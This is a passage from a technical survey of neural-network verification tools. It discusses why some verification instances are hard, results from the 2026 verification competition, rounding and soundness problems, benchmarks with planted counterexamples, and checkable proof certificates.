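Extra neurons alone usually made little difference, but extra unstable neurons made some instances many times slower. The medians are low because many instances were trivial and start-up took most of their solving time. The means probably understate the effect on harder instances, since a run that timed out counts only up to the time limit. On the two convolutional benchmarks, 55 rewritten instances had timed out for at least one of the tools. Li and Nguyen reran them with 20 minutes each, and only seven were solved.

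The SRI ResNet row fits the pattern less well than the others. There, α,β-CROWN took four times as long on the control networks, and timed out on some that it could solve in both the original and the rewritten form. Changing a network's layout can evidently slow a verifier or make it time out for reasons unrelated to instability.

α,β-CROWN was not slowed down at all on ACAS Xu. It can split either inputs or neurons, as Kaulen and colleagues note, and with only five inputs it has little need to split neurons. Troxell and colleagues found the same pattern on different instances: the share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when the effective gradient dimension was small. So unstable neurons seem to matter mostly when there are too many inputs to split.

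The added instability is also unusual because the inputs to a and b always have opposite signs. Most of the 16 cases in the example are therefore impossible, and a verifier that detected such pairs could undo the rewriting. Naturally unstable neurons needn't be related this way. The experiment shows that instability can make a fixed function much harder to verify, but the size of the effect may differ in ordinary networks.

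The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter instances, some original and some rewritten. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, proving 96 and finding counterexamples for the other 24. NeuralSAT, from the group that developed ReluSplitter, proved 84, PyRAT 70 and SuperSimple 28, and all three also found the 24 counterexamples. The published totals combine original and rewritten instances, so they do not show how much of the difference between tools comes from the rewriting.

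### Radius and distance to the decision boundary

A larger radius increases the looseness and reduces the margin at the same time. Suppose a first-layer neuron has input z₀ at the centre of the box and weights w₁, …, w_d. Its input then ranges over

z₀ ± ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|),

so it becomes unstable once ε times the sum of the weights' sizes exceeds |z₀|. Meanwhile the larger box may reach inputs closer to the decision boundary, where two classes have equal scores, until it crosses the boundary and the property becomes false. This applies to a single network. Comparing radii across different networks is misleading, because training can make one network easier to verify at a large radius than another is at a small one.

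Troxell and colleagues created instances close to the boundary by using a mixed-integer solver to compute the exact radius at which each network first fails, then choosing a slightly smaller one. Each of five verifiers gave correct answers on between 19 and 27 of these 31 instances. The networks must be fairly small, since the solver could find their exact radii, so the narrow margin probably caused much of the difficulty. On another of their designs, in which every layer shrinks the perturbation, all five verifiers proved all 50 instances.

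Filtering a benchmark also makes it harder to verify, because the remaining images are concentrated near the boundary. Removing the images that CROWN can prove robust eliminates those with wide margins, and removing the images that an attack can break eliminates most of those beyond the boundary.

### Activation functions

The vision transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks have the same number of inputs, perturbation radius and time limit, and both exclude images that plain CROWN can prove robust. α,β-CROWN proved 76% of the CIFAR-100 instances that it did not refute, but only 62% of those for the transformers, even though the transformers are 30 to 55 times smaller. The products and softmax in attention may explain the difference.

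Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. The transformers were trained mainly on attacks, with at most a small interval loss, and this tightens a verifier's bounds much less than training with a large interval loss. When Shi and colleagues let a verifier split only the ReLUs in similar transformers, it verified almost as many images as when it could split every function. This suggests that too few splits at the other functions do not fully explain the remaining failures, although loose bounds on attention could still be responsible.

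The binarised traffic-sign networks add little evidence about activation functions, since at most nine of their 45 properties can be true.

### The form of the property

The property being verified can affect difficulty even when the networks have the same design. Tools that perform almost equally well on the standard ACAS Xu properties differ widely on a benchmark that appears to compare two ACAS Xu networks, probably because they have to bound the difference between two outputs that depend on the same inputs.

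The drone benchmark has a similar difficulty. Its networks include a controller, a model of how a small drone moves, and a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. The drone settles at its target if V falls at every step. To prove this, the verifier must bound the difference between V before and after a step, and these two values are nearly equal. Each property covers a ring of states in which V lies between two limits. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of these properties and no other tool proved any, although the network is the smallest in the table.

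Properties that require at least one of several conditions to hold are also harder to verify. In a competition benchmark based on the object detector YOLO, the verifier must determine whether at least one predicted bounding box still identifies the object after any permitted change to the image. The detector proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. If a single box identifies the object in every permitted image, one bound can prove the property. If different boxes are needed for different images, the verifier has to split the region of permitted images, even if its bounds are exact. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, and SuperSimple proved eight.

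### Why refuting is often quicker

A proof has to cover the whole region, whereas an attack needs only one counterexample and is unaffected by loose bounds. ReluSplitter, for example, rewrites a network without changing its outputs or, except where a ReLU switches, its gradients. An attack therefore follows essentially the same path through both networks, but the verifier has to handle many more cases in the rewritten one.

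Counterexamples also tend to come in groups. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, so if one input violates the property by a clear amount, nearby inputs violate it too. The attack can succeed by reaching any of them.

Disproving a property can still be slow if the region containing counterexamples is very small or gradients don't help locate it, as with the traffic-sign networks. On SoundnessBench, which has counterexamples designed to evade standard attacks, α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none.

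### Predicting which instances will time out

Troxell and colleagues tried to turn these causes into measurements. For each instance, they estimate five quantities without running a verifier:

- the smallest margin found at sample points in the box
- the looseness of plain interval bounds, divided by that margin
- the share of unstable neurons
- the number of clearly different gradients among the sample points, on a logarithmic scale, as a guide to how many linear pieces the region contains
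- the effective gradient dimension

They compared these measurements with the timeouts of α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum on 225 instances of their own and 120 from older benchmarks. The measurements often suggest why a group of instances is hard. For example, the last 16 instances of the MNIST benchmark have a relative looseness of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude higher than the others.

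One of their designs separates the effect of loose interval bounds from the other causes of difficulty. It uses networks whose worst input is always at a corner of the input box, and the sampled gradients show only one linear piece and an effective dimension near zero. Verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the bounds got looser.

The same instances were not hard for every tool. In another design, neurons come in pairs with inputs γ + s and γ − s, where γ is positive and s depends on the image. The two inputs sum to 2γ, so at least one is always positive, but a verifier that relaxes the neurons separately allows both outputs to be zero. PyRAT proved all 14 of these instances, in 21 seconds on average, while NeuralSAT proved six and Marabou two. On the instances close to the decision boundary, NeuralSAT gave 27 correct answers and PyRAT gave 19. Difficulty therefore depends on how well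 a verifier's method suits the instance, so no single score for the instance can measure it.

These are associations, and the five quantities are partly related, since loose interval bounds also make more neurons count as unstable. Troxell and colleagues ran all the tools without a GPU, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. They do not claim their measurements are the only useful predictors, and they mention earlier work that linked verifier performance to coarser features such as architecture and input dimension.

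### The domain or its encoding?

Much of the difference in difficulty comes from how a task is written as a verification query. ReluSplitter is the clearest example because it changes only how the network is written. The choice of inputs usually matters more. The aircraft-taxiing benchmark replaces a camera image with a generator that has four inputs, and tools settle every instance. In MetaRoom, the camera moves in only one direction at a time, but the query describes that movement as 5,376 independent pixel ranges. Traffic signs appear both in the benchmark where tools produced no proofs and in CCTSDB, where only two inputs vary and four tools settled every instance.

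The MalBeWare networks are probably shallow, and the safeNLP classifiers are small only because an unverified transformer does most of the text processing before them. Results on these benchmarks therefore don't show that malware or text classifiers are easy to verify in general.

Other difficulties come from the domain. Five numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft, but no description that short can capture everything a photograph might show. Good image classifiers also need many layers, and a verifier can lose precision at each one.

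Some results for photographs are low mainly because the network itself is not robust. For the retuned CNN-7 network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on so few images that a perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy from 35.5% to at most 36.8%. On the remaining images, the network either gives the wrong answer or has a counterexample, so any further improvement requires training a more robust network.

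## Can a verifier's proof be wrong?

A verifier that uses a sound method can still report a false proof if its code has a bug or its arithmetic rounds a number the wrong way. A proof can also be correct for the network the verifier checked but not apply to the system in use, if that system computes something slightly different.

### Rounding

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers keep only a fixed number of digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Results can also depend on the order of operations, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216 in single precision, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1.

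Rounding can make the verifier's bounds slightly too tight, and it can make the running network's outputs differ from those of the ideal function. These errors are usually tiny, so they tend to matter only when a property holds or fails by a small margin, but an attacker can search for such cases. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that verifiers that neglect rounding can give false proofs, which people can systematically find and exploit.

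A verifier can keep its own bounds valid despite rounding error by using outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and the exact result of a sum is 1.2756. Ordinary rounding gives 1.28, which is too high for a lower bound. Outward rounding gives a lower bound of 1.27 and an upper bound of 1.28, which enclose the exact result.

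The ranges widen slightly at every step, by at most about one part in 8 million per operation in single precision. The loss of speed is usually a bigger problem. Standard GPU routines for matrix multiplication round to the nearest number and add the terms in their own order, so a verifier must either give up these routines or widen the result afterwards by a safe margin. For a sum of n products, a standard margin that covers every order of addition is about n × 2^−24 times the total of the terms' absolute values. For a neuron with 784 inputs, this is about 0.005% of that total.

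According to the tool description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for runs on a CPU. They chose a machine with a GPU for the 2026 competition.

Outward rounding does not always account for rounding errors in the network's own computation. A symbolic bound simplifies (a + 2) − a to exactly 2, but a running network may compute 1.9999999. The verifier needs an extra margin for such differences. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one example of recent work on guarantees for networks run in floating-point arithmetic.

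### The network in the file and the network in use

*No Soundness in the Real World* argues against verifying the full-precision model, because people deploy a different implementation of it. For instance, a phone may store each weight in 8 bits, and a different processor may add the terms of a sum in a different order.

Sometimes the verified network differs from the original by much more than rounding. The competition benchmark NN4Sys includes learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of networks, where the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers handle this switch badly or not at all, so NN4Sys uses one larger network trained to replace the tree. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the original tree, even if the two usually give similar predictions.

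### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The competition counts a reported proof as incorrect if another tool has a valid counterexample. It also counts a reported violation as incorrect if the counterexample is missing or invalid. The table breaks down the regular track's incorrect answers by benchmark. SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench are benchmarks for testing the verifiers themselves.

| Tool | Incorrect answers | Where they occurred |
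|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, MalBeWare 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Sheared digits 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug, since fixed, in the code that writes out counterexamples. That bug probably does not explain all 955 incorrect answers. On cGAN, Agate gave 18 incorrect answers, but other tools had proved eight of the 21 properties, so at most 13 could be false. At least five of the violations Agate reported were on true properties.

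The published totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, although they are sometimes enough to identify the type of error. On ACAS Xu, 47 properties are false, and ACT submitted valid counterexamples to 46 of them. At least two of its three incorrect answers must therefore be faulty counterexamples to true properties. For NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP, the totals show only that at least 58 concern false properties. NeuralSAT may have reported false proofs for these or failed to supply valid counterexamples.

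NeuralSAT missed third place because of these errors. It settled 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances correctly, but the penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had left the 94 instances unanswered, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

### Why a false proof can go unnoticed

Unlike a counterexample, a reported proof usually comes with nothing that can be checked. On a hard instance, other tools may also have found no counterexample to contradict it.

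As a result, SobolBox received credit in 2026 for 204 of its openly unsound "holds" answers and had only two incorrect answers in total. On cGAN it received credit for nine "proofs", one more than any tool that uses sound methods.

### SAT ReLU

One remedy is to build instances whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this for SAT ReLU by generating 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas, each with 2 to 100 variables. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, through a construction similar to the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The network's first output evaluates the clauses, and the second checks that every input is 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

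α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright all gave 100 correct answers. PyRAT made no errors but proved only 39 of the 50 true properties.

The satisfiable formulas also test rounding. A counterexample must consist of exact zeros and ones, and at such an input the second output is exactly 0, its limit. If rounding pushes the computed lower bound on that output slightly above 0, the verifier will falsely prove that no counterexample exists. This may explain some of SuperSimple's 14 incorrect answers, though faulty counterexamples would also have counted as incorrect.

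With only one hidden layer and no convolutions or pooling, SAT ReLU cannot expose bugs in the code for those features.

### SoundnessBench

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with counterexamples planted in them. For each network, they worked as follows:

1. Generate 20 random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers each, give each a random label of 0 or 1, and draw a box of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around it.
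2. For ten of the inputs, choose a random point near a corner of the box as the planted counterexample.
3. Train the network to misclassify the planted points while resisting attacks elsewhere in the boxes.
4. Discard a planted instance if the planted point did not become a counterexample or if a stronger attack finds any counterexample in the box. The stronger attacks were AutoAttack and projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps.

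The two training goals conflict, so Zhou and colleagues needed some tricks to achieve both. If f_y is the score of the correct class at a planted point and f_t that of the wrong one, the loss for that point is

max(0, f_y − f_t + 0.01).

The loss reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training does not push the lead higher. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find. Training also reused the attacks from the last 300 passes through the data, because learning to resist a new attack often undid the network's resistance to earlier ones. In tests on four settings, training only on the newest attack produced no hidden counterexamples.

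The result was 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the hidden counterexamples were on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 away from an input that the network classified correctly.

They then ran several verifiers for up to 100 seconds per instance. On two networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its average, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported that they had proved all ten properties with hidden counterexamples when they split neurons. Both tools relied on a library called auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if a pooling window always moved by its own width. When a window moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Because the tools shared the library, their agreement was no evidence that the answers were right.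 SuperSimple also builds on auto_LiRPA.

The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither could process the transformers.

Passing SoundnessBench is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them discard a random share of the new cases at each step of the search. On the four networks tested, the tools gave no false proofs until that share reached 38% to 45%. A verifier could therefore skip a third of the new cases at each step and still pass, probably because its bounds on the remaining cases were too loose to finish a proof.

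The 2026 competition used a new version with two networks and 60 instances. Five tools, including NeuralSAT, each proved 14 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the others. The planted counterexamples are therefore no longer well hidden from the best tools. This makes the benchmark more useful for scoring, because each counterexample one tool finds can show that another tool's proof is false. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, lost first place on it because of a single incorrect answer.

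### A perfect score on vision transformers

In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The designers had filtered out images that an attack could break, and no tool found a counterexample during the competition, so there was nothing to contradict ACT's answers and it received full marks. According to its description, the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound tools for this reason.

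In an earlier case on the same benchmark, Marabou reported proofs for every instance in 2023. Zhou and colleagues write that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

ACT's 100% score is not evidence that it proved anything, because a tool that answers "holds" whenever it finds no counterexample would have scored the same here. None of this shows that ACT's answers are wrong. Many of the 77 properties that α,β-CROWN left undecided may well be true, since a strong attack failed to refute them.

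ACT's performance elsewhere is a reason to doubt its results on the transformers. It proved 35 properties on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and two on the cora benchmark, where the best tools proved 25. On the sheared digits, it received credit for all 64 true properties, so its seven incorrect answers must be on false ones. If those answers were false proofs, the same fault might affect the transformers. ACT does compare its bounds with sampled outputs to detect unsoundness. This can catch gross errors but can easily miss a rare violation.

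A good next test would be to run ACT on the transformers that Zhou and colleagues trained, which contain 20 hidden counterexamples. ACT's result cut α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5, but the overall ranking would be the same without that result.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Counterexamples can be disputed too. After the 2025 competition, Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers had found inputs that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. The organisers published two sets of results, one with a small tolerance and one with none. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV and nnenum swapped places between the two.

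If a tolerance lets inputs slightly exceed their limits, a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. Suppose f(x) = x, the permitted inputs run from 0 to 1, and the property is that f(x) stays below 1.00005. The property holds for every permitted input, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.0001 violates it.

In 2026 the organisers therefore required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted set. They ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for this, on the CPU of the machine type the team had chosen. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and could be used to penalise tools that had reported a proof. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earned full points but did not count against other tools' proofs.

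Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the reference run also rounds its results. In a very close case, rounding could make a property that holds for real numbers fail in the reference run. A tool with a mathematically correct proof would then be penalized.

### Proofs that another program can check

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer write in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and that bugs are inevitable. Proving such a large program correct is usually impractical. Instead, a verifier can write out a certificate for each proof, and a much simpler program can check it.

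Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this to Marabou. They illustrate it with a toy network that has inputs x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1] and computes

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, y = ReLU(b₂).

The property is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The certificate is a tree of cases, each of which ends in a contradiction:

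- **Neuron 1 is inactive.** Then b₁ is at most 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- **Neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive.** Then y is 0, which is not between 0.25 and 0.5.
- **Both neurons are active.** Then b₂ is at least 0, but b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2.

For the last case, the certificate stores the numbers −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0. The checker multiplies the network's five equations by these numbers, respectively, and adds the results to obtain b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂. It then inserts the ends of the input ranges and confirms the contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory. The checker must also confirm that the tree covers both states of every neuron it splits. When the verifier has used a ReLU to tighten a range, the certificate records which rule the verifier applied.

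Isac and colleagues checked Marabou's proofs for four properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 queries, and its certificates contained more than 1.46 million end cases. The checker rejected only 77 of these cases, leaving 97 queries with fully checked proofs. A more precise solver, cvc5, then confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions in those cases were right even though its recorded arguments were wrong.

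Writing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the original query. The slowdown is probably larger in normal use, because Isac and colleagues turned off several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce certificates. They left preprocessing on, but the certificates did not cover it. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still describes proof production as compatible with only some of the tool's features.

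Certificates also tend to be large and greatly increase a verifier's memory use, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). That paper proposes proving the property for a simplified network, then proving separately that the simplification is valid. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead removes unnecessary material from certificates. Its best algorithm made them 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

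The checker also has to be correct. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it correct in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Even with a perfect checker, such a certificate treats the network as a function of real numbers, so it does not cover rounding in the deployed system.

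Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. Marabou's certificates suit verifiers based on the simplex method, but the leading tools compute bounds in large batches on GPUs. Those tools could in principle record every split, slope and multiplier, and a checker could recompute the bounds with careful rounding. But for a single property, a search with 100,000 final cases and 10,000 unstable neurons in each would produce a billion slopes, which take up 4 gigabytes in single precision. The two best tools each proved more than 1,900 properties in the 2026 regular track.
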